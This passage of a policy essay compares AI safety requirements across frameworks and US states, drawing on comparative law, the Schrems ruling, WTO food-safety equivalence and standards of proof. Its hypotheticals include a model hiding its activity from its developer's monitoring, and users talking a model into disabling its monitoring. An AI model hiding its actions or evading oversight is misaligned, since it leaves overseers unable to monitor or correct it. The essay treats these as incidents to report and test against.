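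The two functions are cleanly separate only at a single moment, because good records make later models safer. When Alder builds its next model, its engineers can look up what went wrong last time, while Rowan's will depend on whoever still works there and remembers. Over several years, Alder will probably have the safer models, so the overlap between the functions is no reason to treat the records as optional.

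The opposite worry is that a company may keep thorough records of weak tests. Such a company could well satisfy a requirement for records alone. But an outsider who read the records could see how weak the tests were, which nobody could learn from Rowan's letter. Checkable records help outsiders find out whether a claim is true, and sometimes they will find that it is false.

Convincing outsiders may be a function of a given requirement, or it may be something the reader has added. The wording sometimes helps to settle this, as "demonstrated" does in NIST's Measure 2.6. Where it doesn't, the mapper has to choose, and since reasonable people may choose differently, a mapping should state which function it compares.

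### Adequate for whom?

Two requirements that address the same problem may still not address it adequately. The presumption of similarity is much less help here than it was to Zweigert, who expected every legal system to have a working answer because a society without one would not have survived. That reasoning may be open to question, but the societies he compared had at least been handling contracts and accidents for centuries. AI frameworks are a few years old and have passed no such test, so a framework can address a problem with a paragraph that no one has ever tried out.

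Frameworks also set the level of safety that counts as "adequate" in different places, or leave it open. Measure 2.6 requires that the remaining risk not exceed what the organisation has decided to tolerate, so a cautious hospital and a reckless start-up could both satisfy it with very different amounts of risk. Since two users of the same requirement can reach different levels of safety, mapping it to a requirement from another country can't establish that the levels match.

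A voluntary requirement can work like a mandatory one. Michaels describes a trade dispute in which European governments complained that Japan was restricting semiconductor exports by monitoring the companies that made them. Japan answered that monitoring is not a restriction. The panel that heard the case looked at how the measures operated and found them equivalent to mandatory limits, because Japanese companies treated them as binding. By the same reasoning, Japan's voluntary AI guidelines aren't necessarily weak, but finding out whether companies follow them requires looking at what those companies do.

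Even if requirements A and B both solve the same problem well, satisfying A counts as satisfying B only if whoever is entitled to insist on B accepts A in its place. For example, a driver who is sued in England can't defeat the claim by showing that insurance on the New Zealand model would have compensated the victim just as well, because English law doesn't give the driver that option.

An alternative can sometimes replace what a rule requires. In a Californian case that Michaels cites, a French company had to insure its workers with a Californian insurer, but it already had a policy with a French one. The appeal court released the company from the requirement. The judges reasoned that the rule was meant to ensure that a solvent insurer covered employers adequately, and that a French insurer could do this too. If they had decided that the rule also served to keep insurers within reach of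 Californian regulators, the French policy might not have been enough. The substitution succeeded because people with the authority to accept it identified the rule's function and were satisfied that the alternative fulfilled it.

### The EU's test for foreign data protection

Some areas of law specify what someone must show before one country's rules can substitute for another's, rather than leaving equivalence to the reader's judgment.

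One such test comes from the European Court of Justice's *Schrems* (2015), a judgment on sending personal data from the EU to the United States. EU law allowed transfers only to countries that ensured an "adequate" level of protection. In 2000 the European Commission had decided that a scheme called Safe Harbour met this condition. American companies joined by certifying that they followed a list of privacy principles, and by September 2013 3,246 companies were members, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple.

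In June 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, complained to the Irish data protection regulator that American law and practice did not protect his data from surveillance by the American government, which Edward Snowden had just revealed. The regulator rejected the complaint without investigating it, partly because the Commission had already found American protection adequate. Like the compliance officer, the regulator relied on a match someone else had recorded and did not check it. The Court ruled that a regulator must examine such a complaint with all due diligence, whatever the Commission has decided.

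The judges then explained that a foreign country's protection is "adequate" if it is "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU, even if it isn't identical. The country may use different means from the EU's, provided they prove effective in practice. The Commission therefore has to examine both the content of the foreign rules and the practice meant to ensure compliance with them. Because protection can change, the Commission also has to check its finding periodically, and whenever evidence raises a doubt. The judges gave it little discretion because the right at stake was important and a wrong finding could affect many people.

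Functional equivalence, in Michaels's sense, would have been easier to establish than the equivalence the Court required. Two laws are functionally equivalent if both respond to the same problem, and the Safe Harbour principles did respond to the problem of protecting personal data. The Court also required the protection to reach a set level, with evidence that it did so in practice.

The choice of problem mattered here as well. Safe Harbour at least tried to address careless or greedy companies, but it offered almost nothing against access by governments. Its privacy principles bound the companies that signed up but not the American authorities, and national security took priority over the principles where they conflicted. The Commission's decision contained no finding that American rules limited such access, or that Europeans had any effective legal protection against it.

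The judges also accepted self-certification in principle, but held that its reliability depends on effective ways to detect and punish violations. Yet the Commission itself had reported in 2013 that a significant number of the certified companies did not fully comply in practice. Rowan's letter has the same weakness. It has some value as evidence even though Rowan wrote it, but it would be much stronger evidence if somebody regularly caught companies that wrote such letters falsely.

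The Court declared the Commission's decision invalid, and much of its reasoning concerned what the Commission had failed to establish. The Commission had asserted that the protection was equivalent, so it bore the burden of supporting that claim with findings. Schrems did not have to prove that American protection was inadequate before anyone would investigate.

Until the judgment, however, the decision was binding, and companies lawfully relied on it for fifteen years. An AI crosswalk isn't legally binding, so a company that relies on one of its rows and turns out to be wrong can't claim that it was legally entitled to do so.

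### Equivalence in food safety

The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from contaminated food, pests and disease. These rules can also keep out foreign goods, and Article 4 addresses cases where a country may be tempted to reject imports simply because the producer followed a different procedure.

Suppose an importing country requires cheesemakers to pasteurise their milk, and an exporting country relies on long ageing and regular laboratory tests. Under Article 4, the importing country must accept the other method as equivalent if the exporting country "objectively demonstrates" that this method achieves the importing country's level of protection. The exporting country must also give the importing country reasonable access for inspection and testing if requested.

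Article 4 settles most of what a plain crosswalk leaves open. It compares how well measures protect against the risk, not the procedures they use. The exporter's measures must meet the importing country's level of protection, so showing that its cheese is safe enough for its own citizens isn't sufficient. The exporter must demonstrate this to the importer, but the text doesn't specify the standard of proof.

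The importer has obligations too. Once the exporter has made its case, the importer must accept the foreign measures rather than insist on its own procedure. Under Article 5, it must also avoid arbitrary differences between the levels of protection it applies in different situations, if those differences lead to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. It may not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve the level it has chosen.

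Under Article 3, however, a country's food safety measures are presumed consistent with the agreement if they conform to the relevant international standards. This presumption exists because the member countries agreed to it in advance. A table of matching requirements could work the same way if a law gave it that effect. But the presumption covers only consistency with the agreement, so an exporter that wants a different method accepted still has to go through Article 4.

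### Who has to show it

The two legal tests place the burden on different parties. For data transfers, a public authority must investigate the foreign system on behalf of the people that system might harm. In food trade, the exporting country must show that its rules are equivalent. Neither test allows anyone to presume equivalence merely because both sides have rules on the same subject, leaving doubters to disprove it.

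Readers of crosswalks often presume that mapped requirements are equivalent, although the publisher asserts only that they are related. When a company relies on that presumption, the burden of proof shifts to whoever later suspects that the requirements differ. A regulator or customer would then have to find out what the other framework requires, obtain the company's records and explain why they fall short.

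Article 4 is the better model for a company that wants its work under one AI framework to count under another. Like an exporting country, the company gains from the substitution and has most of the relevant information, so it should have to show that its work reaches the level the second requirement sets, and let whoever applies that requirement check. In return, they should accept good evidence in an unfamiliar form. A crosswalk would still help both sides by showing them which records to look at first.

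Demonstrations cost money, and a poor country may produce safe food but lack the laboratories to prove it. The WTO agreement partly recognises this by requiring importers to consider providing technical assistance when a developing country would need substantial investment to meet their requirements. A small AI developer might need similar help, such as shared testing tools or a simple format for records. Rowan's difficulty is different, because keeping its files would have cost only some disk space. Without those files, an outsider can't distinguish Rowan from a company that did no safety work, so a rule like Article 4 would exclude its model despite six weeks of good work.

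## Legal transplants: whether a copied rule stays the same rule

A rule that one legal system copies from another may look the same but do a different job. Comparative lawyers call such a rule a legal transplant, and they have argued since the 1970s about whether it is still the same rule in its new system. This is the reverse of the problem of functional equivalence, which concerns rules that look different but may do the same job.

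The question matters for mapping American AI law because New York and Illinois took much of their wording from California. A table of the three laws will have many rows with identical text, and a reader would naturally trust those rows most.

### Watson and Legrand

Alan Watson, a historian of Roman law, gave the debate its name. In *Legal Transplants* (Watson 1993), first published in 1974, he found that lawmakers had mostly copied, and he challenged the belief that a society's law grows out of its own circumstances. One of his examples is a set of rules on the property of married couples, which passed from the Visigoths to Spain, then to California, and from there to other western states. He argued that rules shared by such different peoples could hardly depend on a close tie to any one of them. In the later *Legal History and a Common Law for Europe* (2001), he said that lawmakers copy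 because it saves them from having to think.

Watson even thought it would be fairly easy to draft a single code of private law for the whole western world. A former Scottish law commissioner had described how English and Scottish lawyers, trying to write a single contract law for both countries, kept finding that they thought in opposite ways about what was supposedly common ground. Watson found this too academic. He thought practising lawyers and business people notice only that the rules differ, often with irritation, and don't care about habits of thought.

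Pierre Legrand replied in *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'* (1997) that transplants never happen. He argued, roughly, that a rule consists of words and their meaning, and that the meaning comes largely from the people who interpret them. Those people have learned from their upbringing, legal training and colleagues what to look for in a rule. A legislature can import the words but not the interpreters. So, on his account, if words *a* have meaning *x* in one country, they have a different meaning *y* in the country that borrows them, and are therefore a different rule.

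His best example is an English case from 1982, *O'Reilly v Mackman*. The House of Lords decided that someone with a public-law complaint against an authority had to use a special procedure, judicial review, instead of an ordinary lawsuit. French law had long drawn a similar line between public and private cases, but that line had developed alongside courts that investigate cases themselves, a distinct state administration, and judges who were experts in how it worked. England had none of these, and its lawyers were left arguing about which cases were public and which were private.

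The example shows that a borrowed distinction can work quite differently in the legal system that adopts it, but not that every borrowed rule must. Legrand partly acknowledges this gap. When he discusses some Roman sales rules that Watson had traced to France and Prussia, he admits that he is asserting a difference in meaning before anyone has demonstrated it empirically.

### What they still disagree about

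Watson's reply resolves much of the dispute. He said he had long maintained that a rule changes when another country borrows it. He found it hard to imagine anyone expecting a borrowed rule to operate exactly as before, and suspected that he and Legrand were largely using "transplant" in different senses.

Watson compared legal transplants to the tomato seedlings he grew and sold. A buyer plants a seedling in a yard with different soil, fertiliser and sun, where it may flourish or wither. As Watson understood him, Legrand would have to say that it is no longer the same plant and that nobody had transplanted anything.

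Watson and Legrand disagree about whether to call a copied rule the same rule, which is a question about words that a company with a filing deadline can ignore. They also disagree about the facts. Watson maintains that identical rules make two legal systems much more similar, even if judges interpret them differently, and that a shared text may gradually lead lawyers in both places to think alike. Legrand maintains that only the wording becomes similar.

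A developer that has satisfied officials in California would like to send the same documents to New York. If Watson is right, most of them will probably be enough, but if Legrand is right, the developer has no good reason to assume so. Neither view helps much in predicting which rules will change most when another jurisdiction copies them.

### Kahn-Freund on power

In *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (1974), the labour lawyer Otto Kahn-Freund arranged legal transplants along a scale. It runs from moving a carburettor to another car, where a mechanic can expect it to work, to transplanting a kidney, which the new body may reject.

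Kahn-Freund thought a rule's place on this scale depends mostly on how closely it is tied to the distribution of power in its home country. In his view, differences in climate, wealth and religion had become less of an obstacle to borrowing, while political differences had become more of one. Rules about divorce or dismissing an individual worker might therefore be fairly easy to borrow. Rules that decide who governs, who judges, or how unions and employers bargain are, like kidneys, much harder to transplant.

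Britain had just tried such a transplant with the Industrial Relations Act 1971, which borrowed from American labour law. One provision presumed that written collective agreements were legally binding unless the parties stated otherwise. Unions and employers had long managed without the courts, and they routinely stated that their agreements were not binding. Parliament repealed the Act in 1974.

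Kahn-Freund's scale is useful because it applies to individual clauses. A single statute can contain clauses at both the carburettor and the kidney ends of the scale, so a mapper can ask of each row whether it describes a thing or gives someone authority over it. This takes some judgement, since a clause that looks purely technical may turn out to shift power.

### Teubner on irritants

Gunther Teubner disliked the transplant metaphor because it allows only acceptance or rejection. In *Legal Irritants* (1998), he proposed that an imported rule irritates the legal system that receives it and sets off a series of changes nobody planned. The system has to reinterpret the rule in its own terms, but it also has to adjust to the rule, and so do the businesses and other institutions the rule affects.

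His example was good faith, a phrase that a 1993 European directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts brought into British law. German courts had spent most of a century building an elaborate body of doctrine on their own good-faith clause. English judges distrusted such broad principles, and in 1992 the House of Lords had rejected a duty to negotiate in good faith because it conflicted with the adversarial position of the negotiating parties.

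Teubner predicted that the phrase "good faith" would change British contract law, but not by reproducing the German doctrine. That doctrine had developed in an economy where firms and trade associations cooperated closely over long periods, while relations between British firms were more distant. A directive meant to bring European laws together could therefore create new differences between them.

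The House of Lords first applied the clause in 2001, to a bank's terms on interest. Lord Bingham explained good faith as fair and open dealing, and the bank won. His reading fits Teubner's prediction reasonably well, because it neither rejected good faith nor adopted the German doctrine. But this is one case about a loan agreement, and Teubner's larger claim about whole economies would need much more evidence.

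### The cross-country evidence

These arguments rely on a few chosen examples. Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard tried a more systematic approach in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2003), using data from 49 countries.

They first separated countries that had developed their own formal legal order from those that had imported one. They then classed an importer as receptive if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions, or if its people already knew the law's basic principles, as British settlers in Australia did. The other importers met neither condition and had often received their law from a colonial power.

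The researchers measured how well each legal system worked, which they called "legality", by combining survey ratings of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that a government would seize property or break contracts. They then tested whether legality depended more on how a country had received its law or on which legal family, such as the English or the French, the law came from.

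How a country received its law mattered more than its legal family. Countries with home-grown or well-received law had clearly higher legality than the unreceptive importers, and higher legality went with higher national income. The effect of legal family depended on the measure of legality.

A study of this kind can't fully separate the effect of reception from the effects of whatever else came with it. Settlers who brought law to a country also brought money, schools and trading links, while colonial governments often damaged the places where they imposed their codes. Deciding whether a country "adapted" its law also takes judgement, and researchers in the 1990s already knew which countries had prospered. The result is decent evidence that reception matters, but weak evidence of how much it matters.

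By these criteria, New York and Illinois are about as receptive as borrowers can be. They share a language, a common-law tradition and a set of companies with California, and both adapted what they took. The study therefore gives some reason to expect their laws to work, though not necessarily in the same way as California's. Adapting a rule helps a transplant succeed, but each change may mean that evidence that satisfied California's rule doesn't satisfy the borrower's.

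### How California's text reached New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own version of the RAISE Act before the state borrowed from California's SB 53. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the original required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had agreed with the legislature to amend it, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

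The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) clearly copies language from California's SB 53. In SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, the legislature declares that California is "leading the world" in AI and hopes for advances in medicine and in "wildfire forecasting and prevention". The New York bill makes the same claim about New York and also expresses hope for better wildfire forecasting.

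Illinois followed in July 2026 and borrowed from both. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws share "the same core regulatory template". All three define catastrophic risk, in nearly the same words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in one of three ways, including by "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The laws also share a definition of a critical safety incident, a list of ten topics that a developer's published safety framework must cover, and most of the text on the transparency report that accompanies a new model.

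The table shows where the wording differs. The Illinois column follows the engrossed text of the General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published framework | "describes how" the developer "approaches" ten topics | "describes in detail how" it "handles" them | "describes how" it "approaches" them |
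| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or after learning enough for a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief that it occurred |
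| Departing from quarterly summaries of internal-use risk | The developer specifies another reasonable schedule | The office must agree | The agency must agree |
| Agency's power to make rules | To recognise equivalent federal rules | General, including further reporting duties | No general clause; the agency lists equivalent federal rules |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

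In all three states, the deadline falls to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit.

Kahn-Freund would probably have recognised this pattern. New York and Illinois copied the definitions and lists of topics, the equivalent of his carburettors, almost unchanged, but rewrote several of the clauses that give someone authority. The fourth row is a small but clear example. California lets the developer choose another schedule and inform the state. New York and Illinois kept most of that sentence but added that the state has to agree.

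His theory doesn't explain everything here. New York's 72-hour deadline was already in its original bill, so it reflects legislators' earlier choice more than resistance to California's text. One important allocation of power also stayed the same, since in all three states the attorney general sues developers for penalties under the copied duties.

### Two words in the framework clause

Specialists disagree about whether New York's framework requirement differs from California's. METR reads New York's as requiring more detail. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's summary, describes the two frameworks as identical.

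Justine Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, a crosswalk published for the Future of Privacy Forum, agrees with the law firm and labels this row "Largely Identical". It is much better than most AI crosswalks because it quotes the text and comments on the differences. Gluck notes that California uses the verb "approaches" where New York uses "handles", and suggests that this may make no practical difference, or may hint that New York expects more about how a process actually operates.

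But her quotation of New York's clause, which cites the companion bill A9449, doesn't contain the words "in detail", though the Senate text does. A developer that relied on the row would miss these words, which affect what evidence it needs. A framework that names a threshold for dangerous capabilities in one sentence describes how the developer approaches thresholds, but it is harder to argue that it does so in detail.

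It's not yet clear how much harder "in detail" makes compliance, because the Act doesn't define the phrase. But the Act lets the new office make rules to implement the law, and a rule on the contents of frameworks could replace the vague phrase with a checklist. California's emergency office has no comparable power under SB 53.

### What the states accept in place of their own rules

All three laws let a developer follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the state agency has recognised the federal rule. To qualify, the federal requirements must be, in the wording of all three laws, "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's.

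If a federal agency required reports within ten days, the rule would pass on timing in California, where the deadline is fifteen days. Under the same phrase in New York and Illinois, where the deadline is 72 hours, it would very likely fail. This is a modest version of Legrand's point, and it needs no theory of legal culture. The copied phrase refers to nearby text, and that text had changed.

Illinois changed the test as well, adding that a federal rule must require independent audits comparable to the state's. This addition makes sense because a developer that uses the Illinois clause counts as complying with the entire Act, whereas in California and New York the substitution covers only incident reporting.

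None of these clauses treats compliance with one state's law as compliance with another's. New York and Illinois also specify that their duties are cumulative with those under other laws. So a developer can't satisfy New York officials just by showing that it complied with SB 53, however similar the text. It has to show that what it did in California also meets New York's requirement. This is close to the cheese exporter's position under the WTO's food safety agreement.

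### Identical words and different readers

One could draw a stronger claim from Legrand, that even identically worded requirements will call for different evidence because different institutions read what developers send them. Testing this means separating the effect of the institution from the effect of any edits to the wording.

Suppose Alder, the developer with the careful records, finds signs on a Monday morning that a model in internal use has been hiding some of its activity from the company's monitoring. In all three states, such deception is a critical safety incident if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". If the signs are enough for a reasonable belief that such an incident has occurred, Alder must report to New York and Illinois by Thursday morning. Its report will contain a suspicion, some logs and perhaps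 a first guess at the cause. In California, it may have until Tuesday, fifteen days after it found the signs, and could have finished an investigation by then.

That difference in evidence is real, but anyone can find the edits that cause it by reading the statutes. It also runs in only one direction, because Thursday's report would be on time in California, and Alder could amend it later, while a report prepared for California's deadline would reach New York twelve days late.

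The officials who receive the reports matter more where the wording was copied unchanged. None of the laws explains what makes an increase in risk "material", so Alder has to decide, and an official may later question its decision. California's reports go to an office that coordinates the response to fires and earthquakes, whose staff may mainly want to know what is happening and who could be hurt. New York's go to a department that supervises banks and insurers. Since 2017, it has required them to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours and to report each year on their compliance with its rules. Officials with that background may well ask for the records behind Alder's conclusion.

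This is plausible, but other forces favor convergence. Judges in all three states would ultimately decide what the shared phrases mean, and a New York judge could look at how a Californian court had read the same sentence. The governor aligned the laws on purpose, so officials have some reason to keep them aligned. Developers have to publish their frameworks online, and few will want to maintain a vague one for California and a detailed one for New York. If they write one document for the most demanding reader, Californians will get New York's level of detail without having asked for it. Watson expected this convergence, although it would come as much from the companies' convenience as from any change in legal thinking.

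A more serious difficulty is that the argument is a prediction. Neither New York's law nor Illinois's takes effect before January 2027, so no official in either state has judged a filing under them yet, and California's law is less than a year old. The laws' wording already differs in places, but Legrand's theory can't establish that officials will read the shared wording differently.

Evidence will arrive slowly, since California's emergency office must produce annual incident reports from January 2027, New York's office from January 2028 and the Illinois agency by January 2029. The reports will be anonymised and aggregated, so they may show how many incidents were reported to each state but not what evidence persuaded officials. New York's rules would be more informative, as would a case in which a developer sent the same report to New York and Illinois and only one of them asked for more.

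Legrand's argument itself also has a problem. If a rule changes whenever its interpreters do, then it changes when a new official takes over, and two examiners in the same New York office may be applying different laws. Nobody could then compare any two rules, or even be sure of following one for long. Legrand would answer that he supports comparison, provided that it looks for differences first and doesn't treat similarity as the normal result. But to explain how French and English lawyers understand public law differently, he has to understand both and describe them to readers who may know neither, so a fair amount of meaning must carry over to outsiders. He also concedes that part of a rule's meaning exists before anyone interprets it.

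With that concession, a copied rule can change to a greater or lesser degree, and a mapper can check how much row by row. Identical wording is good evidence that two states require the same activity and the same claim. It is weaker evidence that they will accept the same proof, and weaker still where one of them has a regulator that can write its own rules. For the framework clause, a mapper could record the words "in detail", name the office that will interpret them, and leave the entry for sufficient evidence open until that office has published a rule or rejected a filing.

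## What makes two demands for evidence different

Whether an official has enough evidence depends on several things, such as how convincing the evidence must be, who produces it, and how often it must be renewed. One official may be fairly easy to convince but insist on tests by an outside laboratory, while another accepts a developer's own tests but wants new ones every month. A mapper therefore has to compare their demands on each of these points separately.

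### The parts of an evidence demand

Suppose a hospital may buy a model from Alder, the developer with the careful records. Before signing, the hospital wants Alder to show that users can't talk the model into switching off its own monitoring. This demand has seven parts.

| Part | What it settles | The hospital's version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What has to be true | Users can't talk the model into switching off its monitoring |
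| Kind of evidence | What sort of material counts | Records of people trying to make it do so |
| Degree of support | How convinced the checker has to be | Highly confident |
| Producer and burden | Who does the work, and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive | An outside laboratory runs the tests, and Alder loses the sale if they settle nothing |
| Checker and access | Who judges the evidence, and what they may examine | The hospital's engineers, who may read every record and rerun any test |
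| Timing | When, and how often | Once, before the sale |
| Consequence | What happens if nobody shows the claim | The hospital doesn't buy |

A small change to a claim can change the evidence it needs. A list of test results is enough to show that no tester managed to switch off the monitoring. But the hospital wants to know whether its own staff and patients could, and they will use the model for years and may try things that no tester thought of. Alder therefore also needs an argument that the test results apply to them.

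Producing evidence and bearing the burden of proof are separate roles, although one company often has both. Here the laboratory runs the tests, but Alder bears the burden because it loses the sale if the results are unclear. If the hospital had already signed a contract that it could cancel only by showing that the model was unsafe, the hospital would bear the burden, and unclear results would leave the contract in force.

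Access limits what a checker can find, so an outsider could learn more from Alder's files than from the letter from Rowan, the developer that kept no records. Timing matters because models change, so a test from April is weak evidence about a model that Alder retrained in June.

The consequence of failing to show a claim affects how hard people work to produce evidence, though it doesn't change what counts as good evidence. If nothing happens when Alder fails to show the claim, the hospital has only made a request, and Alder may give it low priority.

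### When neither demand is stricter

A bank wants to buy the same model. It accepts tests by Alder's own staff, but it wants a new set every month. Otherwise, its demand is the same as the hospital's.

The hospital is stricter about who produces the evidence, and the bank is stricter about timing. The laboratory's report won't satisfy the bank after the first month, and Alder's monthly tests won't satisfy the hospital, however many there are. The two demands are incomparable, meaning neither is at least as strict as the other in every part.

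A little notation makes this precise. Score each demand on independence and then on frequency, with 1 for the stricter version and 0 for the looser one:

Hospital = (1, 0), Bank = (0, 1).

One demand is at least as strict as another only if none of its scores is lower. The hospital's demand has a lower score than the bank's for frequency but a higher one for independence, so neither is at least as strict as the other. An insurer that wanted monthly tests by an outside laboratory would score (1, 1), and evidence that satisfied the insurer would also satisfy the hospital and the bank.

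Adding up the scores would give the hospital and the bank one point each, and a reader could easily take that tie to mean that the same evidence will do for both. Weighting the scores would break the tie, but the result would mostly reflect the priorities of whoever chose the weights. Some parts can't be scored this way because test records and interviews with engineers are different kinds of evidence, and neither is a stricter version of the other.

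Alder doesn't need to meet the insurer's standard to sell to the hospital and the bank. One laboratory test before the sale and monthly tests of its own will satisfy both, and probably cost much less than twelve laboratory tests a year. A company that applies the strictest version of every part everywhere may do a lot of work that nobody requires.

### More likely than not, or fully convinced

The degree of support is the hardest part to compare because people tend to express it in words such as "confident" or "demonstrated", whose meaning lawyers have long argued about.

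In an American lawsuit between private parties, the side with the burden of proof usually has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. This standard is called the preponderance of the evidence, or in England the balance of probabilities. Engel (2008) reports in *Preponderance of the Evidence versus Intime Conviction* that Pennsylvania jurors are told to imagine putting each side's evidence in its own pan of a scale and to find for the plaintiff if the scale tips even slightly that way. Criminal cases require a higher standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Leubsdorf (2015) found in *The Surprising History of the Preponderance Standard of Civil Proof* that references to the preponderance standard began only in the late eighteenth century, after lawyers had started to talk about reasonable doubt.

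German and Swiss courts have one default standard for both criminal and private cases, which is that the judge must be fully convinced. In a case about a woman who claimed to be Anastasia, a daughter of the last tsar, Germany's highest civil court explained that this means a degree of certainty that "silences doubt without completely excluding it". Neither country's courts have put a number on this. Schweizer (2013), in *The civil standard of proof*, found that scholars who do so choose figures above 90%, some as high as 99.8%. Both countries relax the standard for facts that are notoriously hard to prove, such as whether a doctor's mistake caused an injury.

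On paper, then, a plaintiff whose story seems 75% likely to be true should win in Boston and lose in Berlin.

### The quarrel over the continental standard

In 2002 two American scholars, Kevin Clermont and Emily Sherwin, attacked the continental approach. Engel quotes them calling the continental law of evidence "downright bizarre" and wondering "how civilians can be so wrong", where "civilians" are lawyers trained in the continental tradition. They thought that the high standard burdened plaintiffs too heavily and the search for inner conviction left room for prejudice and mistakes.

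Some arithmetic supports their complaint about plaintiffs. Suppose judges find the plaintiff's story 70% likely in each of a hundred cases, and their estimates are accurate. Judges who apply the American standard will grant all hundred claims and be wrong about thirty times. Judges who require 90% will reject all hundred and be wrong about seventy times. The higher standard prevents mistakes against defendants but causes a larger number against plaintiffs.

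Clermont and Sherwin concluded that continental courts keep the standard mainly because it makes their decisions look legitimate. In a later article, *Standards of Proof in Japan and the United States*, Clermont attributes this benefit to the "myth that its courts act only on true facts". He adds that American courts may have myths of their own.

The Italian scholar Michele Taruffo replied in 2003. According to Engel, he accused the Americans of a "reductivist fallacy" and said they had collected scattered remarks by European scholars, mostly French ones, without checking whether courts behaved as the remarks suggested. He also thought they had confused inner conviction with proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and that their idea of probability was naive. Taruffo (2019), in *Some remarks about relative plausibility*, argued that Americans see a lawsuit as a way to determine which side more likely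 deserves to win, and that continental lawyers don't generally share this view.

Engel defends the continental standard on psychological grounds. He argues that judges and jurors build a story from the evidence, rather than calculating probabilities, and accept it if it is coherent, has no obvious gaps and fits what they know of the world. Most of this happens unconsciously, and they are aware only of the verdict and how confident they feel in it. A court that asks a judge "Are you personally convinced?" is therefore asking about something the judge can observe. Being asked also reminds judges that they are responsible for the result, which may make them more demanding about the story. Engel admits that people who have settled on a verdict tend to give more weight to the evidence for it and less to the rest without noticing, and that the order in which they hear the evidence can influence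 them.

This is a good reason to phrase the standard as a question about conviction, but a weaker reason to set it so high in a dispute about money, where a wrong decision against either side does about the same harm. Taruffo's complaint that nobody had checked what courts do was fair, and it applied to both sides of the debate.

### The threshold that minimises expected cost

Decision theory offers a way to choose the degree of support. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true. Someone who accepts the claim makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, and someone who rejects it makes a mistake with probability *p*. The expected costs are therefore

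accepting: (1 − *p*) × C(wrongly accepting)

rejecting: *p* × C(wrongly rejecting).

Accepting is the cheaper choice when the first line is smaller than the second. The two are equal at the threshold

*p\** = C(wrongly accepting) / [C(wrongly accepting) + C(wrongly rejecting)].

When the claim is that a model is safe enough to release, wrongly accepting it means releasing an unsafe model, and wrongly rejecting it means holding back a safe one.

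| Cost ratio | Threshold | What the ratio means for a release |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 1 / 2 = 50% | An unsafe release is as bad as holding back one safe model |
| 9:1 | 9 / 10 = 90% | An unsafe release is as bad as holding back nine safe models |
| 99:1 | 99 / 100 = 99% | An unsafe release is as bad as holding back ninety-nine safe models |

The formula explains why a country might use different standards in different courts. Most people think convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one, so the threshold in criminal cases should be high. If the two mistakes are about equally bad in a dispute over a loan, the threshold should be about 50%. A judge who required 90% in that dispute would be treating a wrongful order to pay as nine times worse than a wrongful refusal.

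A ratio near 1:1 may be reasonable for a model that sorts holiday photographs, but 99:1 could easily be too low for one that might act outside anyone's control. People will disagree about the ratio partly because the losses fall on different people. Alder bears most of the loss from a delay, while the public may bear most of the harm from an accident. If Alder counts only its own losses and a regulator counts everyone's, they will set different thresholds even if both calculate correctly. A demand for evidence that lets the developer decide how much support is enough, as NIST's Measure 2.6 largely does, also lets the developer decide whose losses count.

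The threshold also depends on how the claim is worded and who bears the burden of proof. At 99:1, Alder should hold the model back if there is more than a 1% chance that it is unsafe. Suppose a law instead lets Alder release the model unless a regulator shows that it is more likely unsafe than safe. A model with a 40% chance of being unsafe could then go on sale. "More likely than not" would be an extremely permissive standard here, despite sounding moderate, because the regulator, not Alder, bears the burden of proof.

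The formula leaves out that a developer who is unsure can usually run more tests, whereas a judge eventually has to decide the case. It also leaves out that people behave differently when they know how they will be judged. In *Deterrence vs Judicial Error*, Demougin and Fluet (2004) point out that common-law courts exclude some relevant evidence, such as whether a doctor was negligent on earlier occasions, so the courts can't be minimising mistakes. Demougin and Fluet show that the American standard combined with these exclusions can instead give people the strongest incentive to take care. A regulator might likewise choose a threshold for its effect on how carefully developers work, not only for its effect on one release.

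Clermont also objects in *A Theory for Evaluating Evidence Against the Standard of Proof* that a single probability can conceal how little anyone knows. One reviewer might put the chance that a model is safe at 95% after reading a summary for an afternoon, and another might reach the same figure after six months with the model itself. Most people would rather rely on the second reviewer. An evidence demand can address this by specifying how much testing must support the figure. That is safer than asking only for a higher figure, because the limits of current tests make it hard to justify one close to 99%.

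### What Swiss judges said and did

Schweizer wanted to know whether judges in the continental tradition use the high standard in their textbooks. In 2012 he sent an online questionnaire to the judges and judicial clerks of the cantons of Berne and Zurich. Swiss clerks are lawyers who help to draft decisions and usually discuss the case with the judge. The 76 judges and 84 clerks who completed the questionnaire made up about a fifth of those in the two cantons. For comparison, 247 members of the German public answered most of the same questions.

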